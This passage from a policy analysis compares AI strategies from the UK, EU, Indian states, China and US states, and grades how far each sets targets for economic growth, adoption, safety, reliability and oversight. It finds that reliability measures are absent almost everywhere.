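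The full report has a section on safety, regulation and assurance, but the UK government also published a one-page graphic that leaves safety out. Its thirteen headline figures and rankings include £68 billion of pledged investment, 185 unicorns, a tenfold rise in computing capacity and an 80% cut in the time taken to spot fraud risks. None concerns safety, reliability or oversight, though there was room to include the number of models tested, which was 30. Most people who look at the plan's results will probably see the graphic or a minister's summary of it, and both the Prime Minister and the technology secretary wrote mainly about jobs, skills, investment and X-rays in their forewords.

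The industry association techUK argues in *Delivery must now be the focus* that people will increasingly judge the plan by whether organisations deploy AI at scale. The government's next package, dated 24 October and described in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), has three headline aims: AI in every postcode, larger home-grown AI firms and protection from threats.

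### Grades for four sets of measures

The table applies the three grades to the EU's two documents, the UK's progress report and the indicators the OECD lists for France. "Tracked" is short for the middle grade.

| Class | EU Digital Decade | EU *Apply AI Strategy* | UK progress report | France's indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Numeric target: 20 million technology specialists by 2030 | Tracked: investment, labour market | Numeric target: 10 million workers trained by 2030 | Tracked: start-ups, investment |
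| Adoption | Numeric target: 75% of firms by 2030 | Tracked: uptake by sector | Tracked: share of chest X-rays | Tracked: AI adoption |
| Benefit | Absent | Tracked: impact by sector | Tracked: time saved | Absent |
| Safety | Absent | Absent | Tracked: 30 models tested | Absent |
| Reliability | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Oversight capacity | Tracked: member states that have named enforcement authorities | Absent | Tracked: institute's staff and budget | Absent |

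The French column is the least certain because it rests on a one-line OECD summary, which may leave out other measures in the strategy. The benefit grade for the *Apply AI Strategy* is generous, given how little the Commission has said about what it will count as impact. The UK's benefit row comes close to a numeric target, since the government wants to halve the time simple planning applications take, but the government gives no date for this.

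Reliability is the only class absent from all four columns, which is odd because it is often the easiest to measure. Anyone who can read a sample of planning documents can check how often a tool misreads them, whereas testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities takes specialists and a laboratory. A plausible explanation is that error rates belong to individual systems, run by a hospital trust or a local council, while national plans mostly report totals. There is no obvious way to add up the errors of an X-ray tool and a meeting transcriber. A national plan could still count the share of public AI systems with a published error rate, but none of the four does.

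### China, the United States and India

China sets higher adoption targets than the EU. In August 2025 its State Council, the country's cabinet, published guidelines for the "AI Plus" initiative, which aims to bring AI into most of the economy. They call for the use of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. They also warn of hallucinations (confident false answers) and discrimination by algorithms, and call for monitoring and early warning of risks, but give no numbers for any of these.

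The White House's AI plan of July 2025 relies more on instructions to federal agencies than on numeric targets. Under its safety instructions, agencies should develop ways to evaluate AI models, test the most advanced ones for national security risks, and prepare to respond to AI incidents. This work would produce measures of safety if agencies published the results, but the plan does not set a number of tests or a date.

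India's technology ministry came closer to counting harm in its November 2025 AI governance guidelines, which recommend a national database of AI incidents. Such a database records only what people report, so a rising total in its early years could mean either that more systems are failing or that more people know where to report incidents.

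## Targets in state and provincial plans for economic growth

India's states could supply much of the information for a national incident database, but their own AI plans are mainly about the local economy. Kawale (2026), in *Multiple states roll out independent AI policies to drive investment, jobs*, found that most of the plans focus on training people for AI-related work, and that states also offer incentives for research and capital spending. Kawale counted five states with an AI policy at the end of April 2026, including Maharashtra, which had just adopted one. Goa had just published a draft.

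### The largest targets

Maharashtra, the Indian state that includes Mumbai, announced an unusually large number of targets. It aims to attract more than Rs 100 billion (about $1 billion) of investment and create more than 150,000 jobs by 2031, according to The Hitavada's *Mah announces AI policy, envisages Rs 10,000 cr investment* (2026). The government also plans to train 200,000 people, provide 2,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs) and develop 50 AI tools. It will pay up to 20% of the cost of adopting AI for 5,000 small and medium-sized firms.

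The investment target is about Rs 667,000 (roughly $7,000) per job. That is very little for an industry that spends heavily on chips and data centres, so the jobs figure probably includes a lot of work outside AI companies. The official term, "employment opportunities", is broad enough to cover such work. The target for small firms counts the firms that receive support, whether or not they keep using their new tools.

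Maharashtra's policy also commits the state to a permanent framework for ethical AI and requires every department to undergo an annual "AI readiness audit". The name suggests that the audit will check whether a department has the data and staff to start using AI, which would mostly encourage adoption. It would also measure oversight capacity if it checked how the department controls the AI systems it already has. The state's technology minister said that Maharashtra would be the first Indian state with a separate framework for ethical AI, although Tamil Nadu had adopted one in 2020.

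In October 2026 the state set up three committees to run the policy. Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra Sets Up 3 Panels To Monitor AI Projects, Approve Incentives* (2026) describes a steering panel under the state's top civil servant, an executive committee that approves subsidies and a technical committee that assesses proposals. Progress reviews will take place every quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Maharashtra Govt Sets Up 3-Tier Panels to Oversee AI Policy, Approve Incentives* (2026). Those reviews could cover errors and complaints, but based on the numbers announced so far, officials would discuss investment, jobs and training.

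Maharashtra made its more specific promise on safeguards after opposition legislators objected that the state had installed facial recognition in the legislature building without consent. A minister promised to set up an expert committee within 30 days to write operating procedures for AI, according to Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra Govt To Set Up Expert Panel Within 30 Days* (2026).

The other large Indian states have published fewer numbers. Telangana aims to train 500,000 people by 2027, and its chief minister has announced a Rs 10 billion fund for startups. Karnataka proposed spending Rs 500 million over five years on a centre for applied AI, according to the trade magazine Elets eGov, but this does not commit the state to any result. Odisha's 2025 policy has skills as one of its four pillars, but Goa's official comparison of state policies gives no training number for Odisha. IMPRI's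 *Rajasthan AI/ML Policy 2026* (2026), an analysis by an Indian research institute, reports that Rajasthan's planned AI centre, whose duties include monitoring and evaluation, was not yet operating.

Goa's draft sets a training target of 50,000 certified professionals, a tenth of Telangana's figure but larger relative to population. It equals about 3.4% of Goa's population at the 2011 census, the last that India completed, compared with 1.4% for Telangana and 0.2% for Maharashtra. These percentages don't show how many AI workers employers in each state will need.

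Chinese cities and provinces often set targets for the size of the AI industry, as the national plan of 2017 did. Beijing's plan for 2023 to 2025 called for a core AI industry of 300 billion yuan by 2025. In November 2023, Guangdong province set the same target, along with one of more than 2,000 AI companies. Together, the two industry targets exceed the 400 billion yuan that the national plan had set for the whole country by 2025. The industry had grown since 2017, and local governments also have some freedom over what they count. Shenzhen, a city in Guangdong, later aimed for 800 billion yuan by 2026 from AI devices alone, a category that includes phones and computers with AI features.

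Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate in the United Arab Emirates, has a digital strategy for 2025 to 2027 that mainly concerns the government's own services, though its headline targets include economic growth. The government is spending 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) and expects the strategy to add 24 billion dirhams to the emirate's output and create more than 5,000 jobs by 2027. It also plans to introduce more than 200 AI systems and automate 100% of government processes. Under that target, leaving a process unautomated because it is too risky would count as a shortfall.

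| Government | Headline growth targets | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Maharashtra | Rs 100 billion of investment, 150,000 jobs | 2031 |
| Telangana | 500,000 people trained | 2027 |
| Goa (draft) | 50,000 certified professionals | 2030 |
| Beijing | Core AI industry of 300 billion yuan | 2025 |
| Guangdong | Core AI industry of 300 billion yuan, 2,000 companies | 2025 |
| Shenzhen | AI device industry of 800 billion yuan | 2026 |
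| Abu Dhabi | 24 billion dirhams of added output, 5,000 jobs | 2027 |

### Maryland's tracker

US states have fewer such lists, which fits BCG's finding that few of them have a well-defined strategy for AI's effect on their economies. States often set numerical requirements in the conditions for incentives instead. For example, a company must create at least 100 full-time jobs and invest at least $100 million to qualify for the AI tax credit that New Jersey introduced in 2024.

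Maryland measures AI's effects on its economy without setting targets. The Comptroller of Maryland, who collects the state's taxes, publishes the *Maryland AI Economic Impact Tracker* (2026), a public dashboard updated quarterly. It covers AI jobs, projected job losses, and the adoption and effects of AI in businesses.

The job figures come from a project by the University of Maryland and the labour market data firm LinkUp. Researchers labelled 200,000 job advertisements by hand, then used language models to classify every advertisement in LinkUp's database since January 2018. They count a job as an AI job only if it requires technical skills such as deep learning or computer vision. This excludes jobs that only involve using a chatbot, and jobs building or running data centres. Maharashtra's figure of 150,000 jobs would probably be much lower under this definition.

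Employers in Maryland posted 3,600 AI jobs in the first nine months of 2026, 79% more than in the whole of 2025. The national increase was also 79%, so Maryland's growth is weak evidence that the state government's actions had any effect. A state with a jobs target could easily have presented the same rise as a success. In the third quarter, AI jobs made up 1.5% of all postings in the state, up from 0.6% a year earlier but below the national share of 1.8%. The tracker doesn't record whether postings lead to hires.

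The tracker also covers job losses, which the Indian targets omit. By the end of September 2026, U.S. employers had attributed 120,136 of the job cuts they announced that year to AI, 21% of the total. The Comptroller's office acknowledges that data on jobs actually lost to automation are limited, so it uses projections from an index by Tufts University researchers. The index estimates how vulnerable each occupation is and converts this into lost jobs and wages by state. According to the tracker, such projections range from very limited disruption to widespread job losses, depending on how fast businesses adopt AI.

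Losing a job to AI is a harm, but it fits better with the economic measures than with safety because it can happen even when the software works as intended. The tracker does not count AI failures. It is meant to help forecast the economy, tax revenue and the budget, and a tax office has little reason to measure how often a company's AI is wrong.

### Incident counts in Goa's draft

Goa went further than Maharashtra. The April draft of the Government of Goa's *Goa Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy 2026* (2026) includes incident counts alongside clear growth aims. The state launched the policy on 26 October, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Goa launches AI Policy 2026* (2026), and may have changed the indicators before then.

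In the introduction, the government promises yearly targets for AI startups, jobs, small firms supported and AI deployments in departments, and presents them as a way to measure "tangible economic and social outcomes". Two are economic measures and two count adoption, so none would show whether a deployment had helped or harmed anyone.

The chapter on indicators has a wider range of measures. The government would count AI incidents and track how often they recur after officials have corrected the cause. It would also track the number of complaints about AI, the median time to resolve them, satisfaction with AI-enabled services, the share of planned audits completed and the average time taken to act on audit findings. Recurrence is particularly useful because an incident that keeps recurring suggests that the repair failed, whereas a rising total may only mean better reporting.

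Most of the numeric targets are for growth. Goa aims to have five global AI companies by 2028, support 200 small firms each year, train 500 teachers by 2027 and certify every technical graduate in AI by 2028. The clearest numeric target on oversight is for departments to sort 100% of the government's AI systems into risk tiers by December 2027.

The draft also has an indicator for the share of high-risk systems with a completed impact assessment, but no target. It may not need one, because departments must complete the assessment before a high-risk system goes into service. A figure below 100% would mean that a department had broken this rule or was still running an older system.

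The draft sets no targets for reliability. For example, in its chapter on deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video that misrepresent real people), the government aims to evaluate and buy or develop a detection tool by 2027, but the draft has no target for the tool's accuracy. The government classifies such tools as high-risk when police use them to decide whether evidence is genuine. A detector that is often wrong could help convict an innocent person or discredit a real recording. The government does set time limits for handling victims' complaints: 24 hours to acknowledge one, 48 hours to ask a platform to remove the material and seven days to update the victim.

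Each centre of excellence would receive Rs 100 million over five years. Impact assessments, audits and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) share a budget line, but the government would specify the amount later. The assessment process was due to be working by September 2026, a month before the policy launched.

The consultation helps explain the emphasis on growth. The Goan, a local newspaper, reported at least 57 suggestions from industry bodies, trade groups and educational institutions. Many were for skills programmes and wider use of AI. People who had received a wrong decision from a government system probably had no association to speak for them.

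### Tamil Nadu's scorecard

Tamil Nadu, in the south of India, is the best test of whether a state will measure AI safety in practice. The Government of Tamil Nadu's *Tamil Nadu Safe & Ethical Artificial Intelligence Policy 2020* (2020) requires state bodies to evaluate an AI system before they buy it or release it to the public. The main tool is the DEEP-MAX scorecard, which comes from a 2019 article in an academic journal. It has seven items, one for each letter of the name. The policy contains no fixed test for any of them, but its discussion of AI's risks suggests what an assessor would look for:

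- Diversity: whether the training data represent people of different genders, languages, ethnic groups and religions.
- Equity: whether the system treats people fairly, without gender or racial bias.
- Ethics: whether it respects human and environmental values such as dignity and compassion.
- Privacy and data protection: whether it keeps users' personal data safe.
- Misuse protection: whether there are barriers to using it for other purposes. The policy's example is a tamper-proof record of every change to the database of criminals' images behind a facial recognition system.
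- Audit and transparency: whether the supplier can explain a decision, and whether there is a record for use in a dispute.
- Cross-geography and cross-society performance (the X): whether it works for places and communities with poor data or little internet access.

Each item scores 1 if the system meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Assessors can skip an item that doesn't matter for a particular use, such as diversity for a tool that identifies crop pests. The state's e-Governance Agency, which develops its digital services, was to replace this scoring with a scale from 0 to 10 based on standard test data. Because systems can change as they learn, the policy suggests rescoring them at least every six months. The scores would go on a blockchain (a shared record that is very hard to alter) open to the public, and another register would be used until the blockchain was ready. The government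 could set minimum scores and recall systems that fell short.

This is a more concrete commitment than most governments have made. If officials had kept it, Tamil Nadu would now have six years of public test results for every AI system it uses.

The scorecard still has a large gap, because no item measures how often the system is right. The last item comes closest, but a tool that performs equally badly everywhere could pass it. The pest tool could score 1 on all six remaining items and still name the wrong pest in a third of photographs, leading farmers to spray the wrong chemical. The scores are also binary, so a supplier that can explain most decisions might get the same 1 as one that can explain nearly all of them, depending on the assessor.

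The e-Governance Agency has several roles that could conflict. Its technology centre builds AI systems for departments and advises them on buying others, while the agency helps them score systems and would run the public register. In the order that adopted the policy, the Government of Tamil Nadu (2020) also made the agency responsible for implementing and monitoring it. The policy provides for a separate monitoring committee, with senior officials and outside experts, under the state's top civil servant. But the government only "encouraged" departments to update scores and use the public register, so a department that did neither might not have broken any rule.

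There is little sign that the scoring happened. Goa's 2026 comparison of state policies has a column for reported outcomes, where Tamil Nadu's entry mentions that its ethics policy is in force but gives no scores. One aim of the AI mission that the state set up in 2024 was to establish guidelines on bias, transparency, accountability and privacy, which the 2020 policy already covered (Government of Tamil Nadu, 2024). In August 2026, the state's AI minister described the scorecard in the future tense. Deccan Chronicle's *TN Pushes AI, Digital Governance And High-Speed Connectivity* (2026) reports that AI systems "will be assessed" under the policy's framework.

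The same report gives figures for cybersecurity. Between September 2020, the month the AI policy began, and July 2026, Tamil Nadu's response team identified more than 1,500 vulnerabilities, handled over 475 incidents and trained more than 3,200 officials. The state was therefore able to count incidents when a team had the job of handling them, but the report gives no equivalent figure for AI. Departments may have scored systems without publishing the results, in which case the public has not had the transparency that the register was meant to provide.

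A newer promise may produce better data. When AI has played a part in a government decision, the people affected will be entitled to know that, to get written reasons in Tamil or English, and to ask a human officer for a review. If the state counted how many reviews overturned the original decision, it would have a reliability measure without building a blockchain or test data. The figure would need careful interpretation, because people rarely ask for a review if they don't understand the decision or don't know they can challenge it.

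The table grades Maharashtra's announced measures, Goa's draft and Tamil Nadu's 2020 policy.

| Class | Maharashtra 2026 | Goa draft 2026 | Tamil Nadu 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Numeric target: investment, jobs | Numeric target: certified professionals, global companies | Absent |
| Adoption | Numeric target: 5,000 small firms | Numeric target: 200 small firms a year | Absent |
| Benefit | Absent | Tracked: satisfaction with services | Promised: studies of users' experience |
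| Safety | Absent | Tracked: incidents, recurrence, impact assessments | Promised: scores for every system |
| Reliability | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Oversight capacity | Promised: yearly readiness audit | Numeric target: all systems classified by risk | Absent |

The grade for Maharashtra's readiness audit is generous, for the reason given earlier. Tamil Nadu's policy contains no economic or adoption measure, although the government says it wants more investment in AI research and wider use of AI. The policy's monitoring committee would add to oversight capacity, but the policy does not commit to counting or publishing the committee's reviews.

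### Why growth targets dominate

States compete for the same companies and workers, and national governments sometimes encourage them to. The Indian government's *States' Startup Ecosystem Ranking*, run by Startup India, gives each state a percentile score for areas such as institutional support. A state can therefore improve its support for startups and still fall if other states improve more. Goa's AI policy twice mentions the state's "Best Performer" rating in this ranking. There is no comparable ranking of states by how many AI errors they find and fix.

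Goa's comparison tables suggest what officials look for in other states' plans. One table compares five states' policies by time horizon, language technology, ethics framework, training target and most distinctive feature. The inclusion of ethics suggests that states compete to appear responsible, as does Maharashtra's claim to be first. But the ethics row lists principles and institutions, with no results from using them.

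Another table lists what nine states have achieved with AI. Rajasthan's health platform flagged 6 million people as being at high risk, and Gujarat's police control room, which uses face matching, assisted in about 220 serious cases. Uttar Pradesh reported fewer road accidents after installing AI traffic systems. The table does not show how many of the 6 million were actually at high risk or how many people the police cameras wrongly matched. Goa's officials did consider the risks, though, ruling out Andhra Pradesh's use of facial recognition to record school attendance and calling for strict human oversight of surveillance like that in Uttar Pradesh.

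Control over incentives also affects what states measure. Maharashtra can offer companies cheaper electricity for ten years, a refund of stamp duty and up to 20% of their fixed capital investment. Each incentive involves an application, an approval and a payment, so officials can count firms and investment from the scheme's own records. To get an error rate, someone has to check a sample of the system's outputs, and the result may embarrass the department that paid for the work.

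Growth is easier to count partly because governments accept rough counts of it. Goa's targets cover "direct and indirect" jobs, and the indirect figure is usually the direct one multiplied by an assumed ratio. Investment announcements include projects that companies later shrink or cancel. Maryland needed 200,000 hand-labelled advertisements to define an AI job. Officials could accept similarly rough measures of safety, such as the number of complaints that led a department to change a system, without waiting for a perfect definition of an AI incident.

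Officials could reply that regulating AI's safety is largely a national responsibility. Goa's government notes in its draft that the power to regulate online platforms directly belongs to the central government. The state can only ask platforms to remove deepfakes quickly and set up a channel for urgent requests. If a state set a target for the error rates of commercial chatbots, it could not ensure that the target was met.

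The reply is weaker where the state uses its own powers or spends its own money. Kerala's election commission has required parties to label deepfakes and remove them within three hours during local elections. A state needs no new law to test the AI systems it has bought for police forces, public hospitals and benefit offices, or to set conditions on subsidies. Goa's draft applies to government departments and to anyone who receives a state grant, contract or concession for AI work. Maharashtra plans to pay up to a fifth of the AI costs of 5,000 firms, and could require them to report serious failures in return.

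## Measures in state plans for the government's own use of AI

Measures of safety and reliability should be most likely to appear in plans for the government's own use of AI, because the state controls those systems. Five US states (Maryland, Oregon, Tennessee, Texas and Washington), Scotland and the Australian state of New South Wales have published such plans, or broader strategies that also cover public services. These documents include many safeguards, such as risk assessments, audits and human sign-off, but far fewer commitments to report the results.

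States with a reputation for managing AI well do not always commit to publishing safety metrics. Code for America counts Maryland and Texas among its seven leading states and gives Oregon its lowest grade for measuring impact, but Oregon's plan has the clearest proposal for publishing safety metrics.

### Required procedures and reported measures

A required procedure is a step officials must take, such as assessing a system's risks before launch. A reported measure is a published figure about that step or its results. An agency can follow a procedure perfectly without reporting a measure, for example by assessing every system it buys but not publishing how many it assessed or turned down.

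Two ratios would turn most procedures into measures:

coverage = assessments completed / assessments required

refusal rate = systems refused or sent back / assessments completed

Coverage shows whether officials follow the rule, if the state has a complete list of its high-risk systems. The refusal rate shows whether the assessment ever changes the decision. A state with full coverage and no refusals may have chosen its systems well, or its assessors may approve every system they receive.

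Texas already reports figures of this kind for AI training courses. Certain state and local employees must take a certified AI course every year, and the Department of Information Resources, the state's technology agency, decides which courses qualify. By early May 2026 it had received 87 applications, certified 57 and declined 21, according to GovTech's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work*, a trade press report. The other nine were presumably still under review. The department turned down about 27% of the courses it had decided on, which suggests that certification is not automatic. The equivalent figures for AI systems would be how many agencies assessed, how many passed and how many did not.

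Even these ratios would not measure reliability, so a state also has to sample a system's answers once people are using it.

### Oregon's plan, step by step

The most detailed document is the *Final Recommended Action Plan* (2025) of the Oregon State Government Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council, an expert council that Governor Tina Kotek set up in November 2023. The plan has 43 tasks, each with an owner and a deadline of six to 24 months. Twenty of them are assigned wholly or mostly to an AI leader whom the state had not yet appointed.

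If a department wanted to use AI to help decide who qualifies for food assistance, the system would appear in a public list of the state's AI uses under the council's plan. Staff would use a checklist to classify it as high-risk, low-risk or prohibited, and would assess its effects on privacy and on different groups of people. It would need to meet a minimum standard of performance before approval. Because it affects access to benefits, a person would have to review the critical steps and sign off. Auditors would periodically check that this human review still worked, and the department would have a way to switch the system off.

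Every one of these steps would leave a record that somebody could count.

| Procedure | Owner | Deadline | Figure it could produce | Does the task list call for publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of AI uses | Chief technology officer | 6 months | Systems in use | Yes |
| Privacy risk checklist | Privacy leader | 6 months | Share of uses that are high-risk | No |
| Minimum performance thresholds | AI leader | 12 months | Systems that fell short | No |
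| Human sign-off for high-risk uses | AI leader | 12 months | AI outputs that reviewers rejected | No |
| Incident response plan that covers AI | Chief information security officer | 12 months | Incidents that AI errors caused | No |
| Equity metrics and audits | AI leader | 18 months | Differences in results between groups | Yes, every year |

Only the task in the last row of the council's plan includes public reporting of results. The AI leader would develop metrics for progress on bias, on the representation of different groups in data, and on whether systems serve all groups fairly. The leader would also arrange periodic equity audits and publish a yearly report on AI use and the metrics. These audits count as a safety measure because discrimination is a harm.

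The council's principles give accuracy more prominence than its tasks do. The first principle calls for "continuous audits measuring fairness, accuracy, safety, and efficiency", with clear reports to the public, and another calls for quantifiable safety requirements. But the metrics the council names in the reporting task all concern fairness. This may be because its three subcommittees covered security, ethics and equity, so none had accuracy as its main subject. As with Tamil Nadu's scorecard, a tool with the same error rate for every group could do well on these metrics even if that rate were high.

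The performance thresholds come closest to a reliability measure. If the AI leader required, for example, 95% correct answers before approval, each new system would have a test score. The council left the threshold values for later and did not ask the state to publish the scores.

The reporting task is also a recommendation, and the state would have to fund it. The council estimated a need for at least ten new posts, from the AI leader to a trainer for purchasing staff, and warned that the state could not carry out everything at once with existing resources. If the 18 months began in February 2025, when the council delivered the plan, the report was due in August 2026. The State of Oregon's *State Government Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council* page now presents the council's papers as an archive, so any follow-up is up to the new AI leader and the governance body that the council proposed.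 A presentation to the Oregon Legislature lists a state senator and a state representative among the council's members, and they would know which report to ask for. An error rate would be the most useful figure in the report, but the task list does not require one.

### Maryland's single countable aim

The *2025 Maryland AI Enablement Strategy & AI Study Roadmap*, a 17-page plan from the Governor's AI Subcabinet for the state's own use of AI, has one measurable aim. It proposes to raise the percentage of state workers who take the state's AI courses, but gives neither the current percentage nor a target. This is an economic measure even though the workers are civil servants, but trained workers may also be better at catching an AI system's mistakes.

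The rest of the strategy is mostly procedures and studies. The Subcabinet, a group of senior officials, planned to add a formal governance framework to the state's software purchasing process during 2025 and improve it over the year. State agencies would also study AI in 12 areas, including schools, health care and criminal justice, and send the results to the governor and legislature by December 2025. Each study has a named lead agency and most have interim dates, but the agencies have to deliver only findings and recommendations.

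One of the studies comes close to counting incidents. Maryland's elections board runs a portal where people can report election misinformation, and it planned to finish a first phase of data collection by July 2025 and an analysis by December. The study therefore has an owner, a data source and a deadline, and most safety commitments in these plans do not have all three. However, the reports cover falsehoods spread by other people, so they would not reveal mistakes by Maryland's own AI systems.

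The Subcabinet said it was moving slowly on governance because state agencies used relatively little AI at the time and their existing risk processes had been sufficient. This is a fair reason not to build a large bureaucracy but a weaker reason not to measure. With only a few systems in use, officials could have sampled outputs from all of them with little effort and used the results as a baseline when use grew. The Comptroller's tracker of AI jobs shows that the state can do demanding measurement when it wants to.

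For 2026, the Subcabinet wanted "robust monitoring" of larger systems. It hoped to avoid dozens of trial projects that use up resources without yielding benefits. An official with that concern would measure the return on each pilot, as the Subcabinet planned to do for commercial AI tools, but would not necessarily record who received a wrong answer.

### Washington's risk assessments

In January 2024, Washington State's governor ordered WaTech, the state's technology agency, to work out how agencies should use generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. WaTech's *Governor's Executive Order on Generative AI* lists five results of that order, all of them reports or guidelines.

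WaTech's *Implementing risk assessments for high-risk AI systems* (2024) advises agencies to complete a risk assessment before they put a high-risk system into service. The governor's order lists seven things an assessment must cover, including the communities affected, the possible harms, the steps taken to reduce those harms, and whether the system is fit for its purpose. Fitness for purpose is largely a question of reliability, and an assessor could answer it with a test result or simply by stating that the system is fit.

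WaTech wants agencies to record each AI system's risk level during the security and privacy reviews already required. This is efficient and would give the records to an agency that could total them. But WaTech notes that these reviews suit systems about to launch, while suppliers often add AI to software that the state reviewed years ago. A count based on the reviews would miss such software until WaTech changed the process.

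An agency can measure a model that somebody else built without knowing anything about its training. For example, it can check a hundred of the model's answers against the rules. WaTech says that agencies often cannot see how a developer trained a model or what data it used, but that they have significant control over how they use a system.

The guidance links risks to values more than to measures. It matches each of 12 generative AI risks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to the state's principles. For example, it matches confident falsehoods to the principle that AI should be "valid and reliable". If WaTech had matched each risk to a figure, such as the share of sampled answers that were false, agencies could have shown whether they were meeting the principles.

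WaTech looks forward to "powerful, measurable outcomes" in the summary of its *State of Washington Generative Artificial Intelligence Report* (2024), but gives no number for them. It recommends quality checks on all content that generative AI creates. If staff recorded how often they had to correct something, the state would, with little extra work, have a correction rate for every tool. WaTech also warns that people who distrust a chatbot may ask staff the same questions again, and a call centre could count those repeat questions.

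### What Texas counts

Texas has published more numbers than the other governments, mostly on training and participation. The number of certified courses later passed 100, according to GovTech, though the law requires the department to certify only five. The department's own course had more than 60,000 views on YouTube, but anyone can watch it, so the view count is a poor measure of how many employees finished it. The department's AI user group has more than 1,000 members.

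The Texas Legislative Budget Board, which helps lawmakers set the budget, also tells agencies to attach certificates of compliance with AI training and cybersecurity training to their strategic plans. None of the other schedules it lists concerns AI risk. But agencies must also submit and define their performance measures, which could already include an AI system's error rate.

The department has published a standard public notice called AI System Facts. Agencies and local governments are to display it wherever people encounter a public AI system or one that plays a controlling role in an important decision. They do not have to send completed notices back, which saves them some paperwork but leaves the department without an easy way to count these systems and compare what agencies disclose.

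Every Texas state agency regularly reviews its technology, and in 2026 the department added questions about AI to the review. It asked which business applications use AI, whether any of that AI needs "heightened scrutiny" (the state's term for higher-risk systems), and what agencies have done to reduce the risks. All agencies took part between January and March, and the department expected to issue a final report in the fall. If the report gives totals, Texans will be able to see how many higher-risk systems have safeguards. The answers are self-reported and describe precautions, so they would not show how often the systems are wrong.

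These questions build on a Texas law that required a code of ethics for public bodies that use AI, with guidance in line with NIST's framework for managing AI risk. The department adopted the code in February 2026 and expected state agencies to have their own ethics policies by August. The number of agencies that met this deadline would be a simple measure of oversight capacity.

Figures for money and staff are easier to find. The department has asked for about $7.1 million for AI in the 2028 and 2029 budget years, according to GovTech's *DIR LAR Shows Shift From Cybersecurity Expansion to AI*. That money would cover governance, but also helping agencies adopt AI and running test environments. The Texas Legislative Budget Board estimated that a bill to create an AI division in the department would add nine state employees. By comparison, the department transferred 46 cybersecurity posts to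 a new state command in March 2026.

The department's latest strategic plan, for 2027 to 2031, continues in the same direction. It supports pilots, a shared testing space, governance frameworks and ethical standards, according to GovTech's *DIR Plan Highlights AI, Procurement and Cloud Expansion*. The article's figures for the plan's expected results concern purchasing rules. The department estimates that raising the limit on certain contracts could cut buying times by 50 to 70% and save at least $335,000 per purchase. Staff made these estimates because they were asking lawmakers to change the law, and no one has to justify an AI tool's reliability in the same way.

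Individual agencies have plans too. LaFontaine (2026), in *TxDOT updates AI Strategic Plan*, reports that the Texas Department of Transportation has moved small AI trials into everyday operations and uses AI to make highways safer. A fall in crashes would measure the benefit of that work. Measures of the AI's own safety and reliability would include how many hazards it missed and how many false alarms sent out a crew.

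### Completed actions and goals in words

New South Wales measures progress by the share of its own planned actions that it has completed, much as Austria does. The NSW Government's *Strategy Overview* reports that 81% of the 22 actions in the state's AI strategy are complete, which fits 18 of the 22 with the percentage rounded down. One of the state's main achievements was a process for checking AI projects, but the percentage does not measure what problems the process has found.

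The New South Wales process is stricter than those in most US plans. According to the NSW Government, its AI Assessment Framework is mandatory and covers every use of AI in the state administration, and the newest version extends to AI agents. Agencies assess their own projects and send the high-risk ones to an expert committee, according to the state's digital strategy. If an agency underrates a project's risk, the committee never sees it, and a count of high-risk projects would be too low.

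The minister responsible, Jihad Dib, said in the NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* that the framework "ensures agencies identify risks early". Figures on how many projects agencies have assessed would test that claim, but auditors had to produce them. Agencies had assessed 13 of the 15 projects that the state's Audit Office examined, and four had no cyber risk assessment, according to *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* in the trade magazine IDM. The state's Office for AI centralises this work, but the government set it up for an initial period of only two years, and measures of reliability become more useful the longer they are collected.

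In *Scotland's Artificial Intelligence strategy 2026-2031*, the Scottish Government promises to publish "regular reports on progress" and to revise its actions as technology changes, but it is vaguer about what the reports will contain. The outcomes it wants include AI that supports "trusted public service delivery" and good governance in line with the OECD's principles. A progress report on those outcomes could contain error rates and complaints, or a page of examples. The priority actions include a programme to apply commercial and research expertise in AI to public services, and the number of services that took part would be the easiest figure to collect.

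The makeup of the delivery body may also affect what gets counted. According to the Scottish Government, AI Scotland brings the government together with partners such as the enterprise agencies and ScotlandIS, a trade body for technology firms, and one of its early jobs is a larger AI adoption programme for small companies. Such partners are used to counting firms and projects, and none of them runs a benefits office that receives complaints about wrong decisions.

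Tennessee's goals are even harder to test. The state released its first plan in November 2025, and *Tennessee Sets Bold Course for AI Leadership* (State of Tennessee, 2025) presents it as a way to become a national leader in ethical AI adoption. One goal in the *Tennessee AI Advisory Council Charter* (State of Tennessee) is for outsiders to view Tennessee as welcoming to AI innovation and having strong standards for responsibility. The council could measure this with an opinion survey, but good publicity could improve the results and honestly disclosing a failure could worsen them.

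### Promises to publish a safety figure

Of these governments, Oregon and Texas have come closest to committing to publish a figure on safety. Oregon's council recommended the yearly report with metrics on bias, and the Texas department expected to issue its review of agencies' AI in the fall of 2026. Either report may still not be published, especially Oregon's, which depended on new staff. Scotland's progress reports might include a safety figure, but its general promise would not require one.

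The table gives grades for Oregon's recommendations, Maryland's strategy and the measures that Texas officials have described. The Texas column is based mainly on press accounts, so a gap there is weaker evidence that a measure is missing than a gap in Maryland's column.

| Class | Oregon | Maryland | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Absent | Tracked: share of state workers taking AI courses | Tracked: certified courses, compliance with training |
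| Adoption | Promised: yearly report on AI use | Tracked: inventory of AI systems | Tracked: applications that use AI |
| Benefit | Promised in a principle: audits of efficiency | Promised: return on investment from pilots | Absent |
| Safety | Promised: bias metrics and equity audits | Absent for the state's own systems | Tracked: precautions for higher-risk AI |
| Reliability | Promised in a principle: audits of accuracy | Absent | Absent |
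| Oversight capacity | Tracked: at least ten posts requested | Absent | Tracked: budget request, estimated staff |

Oregon's grade for reliability is generous, because the council left accuracy out of the metrics it named for the yearly report. The council did commit, in one of its principles, to having auditors measure accuracy and tell the public, which is more than the EU, the British government or the three Indian states promised. The AI leader could add accuracy to the yearly metrics without amending the plan, since the council left the full list open.

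## Inventories and incident reports required by law

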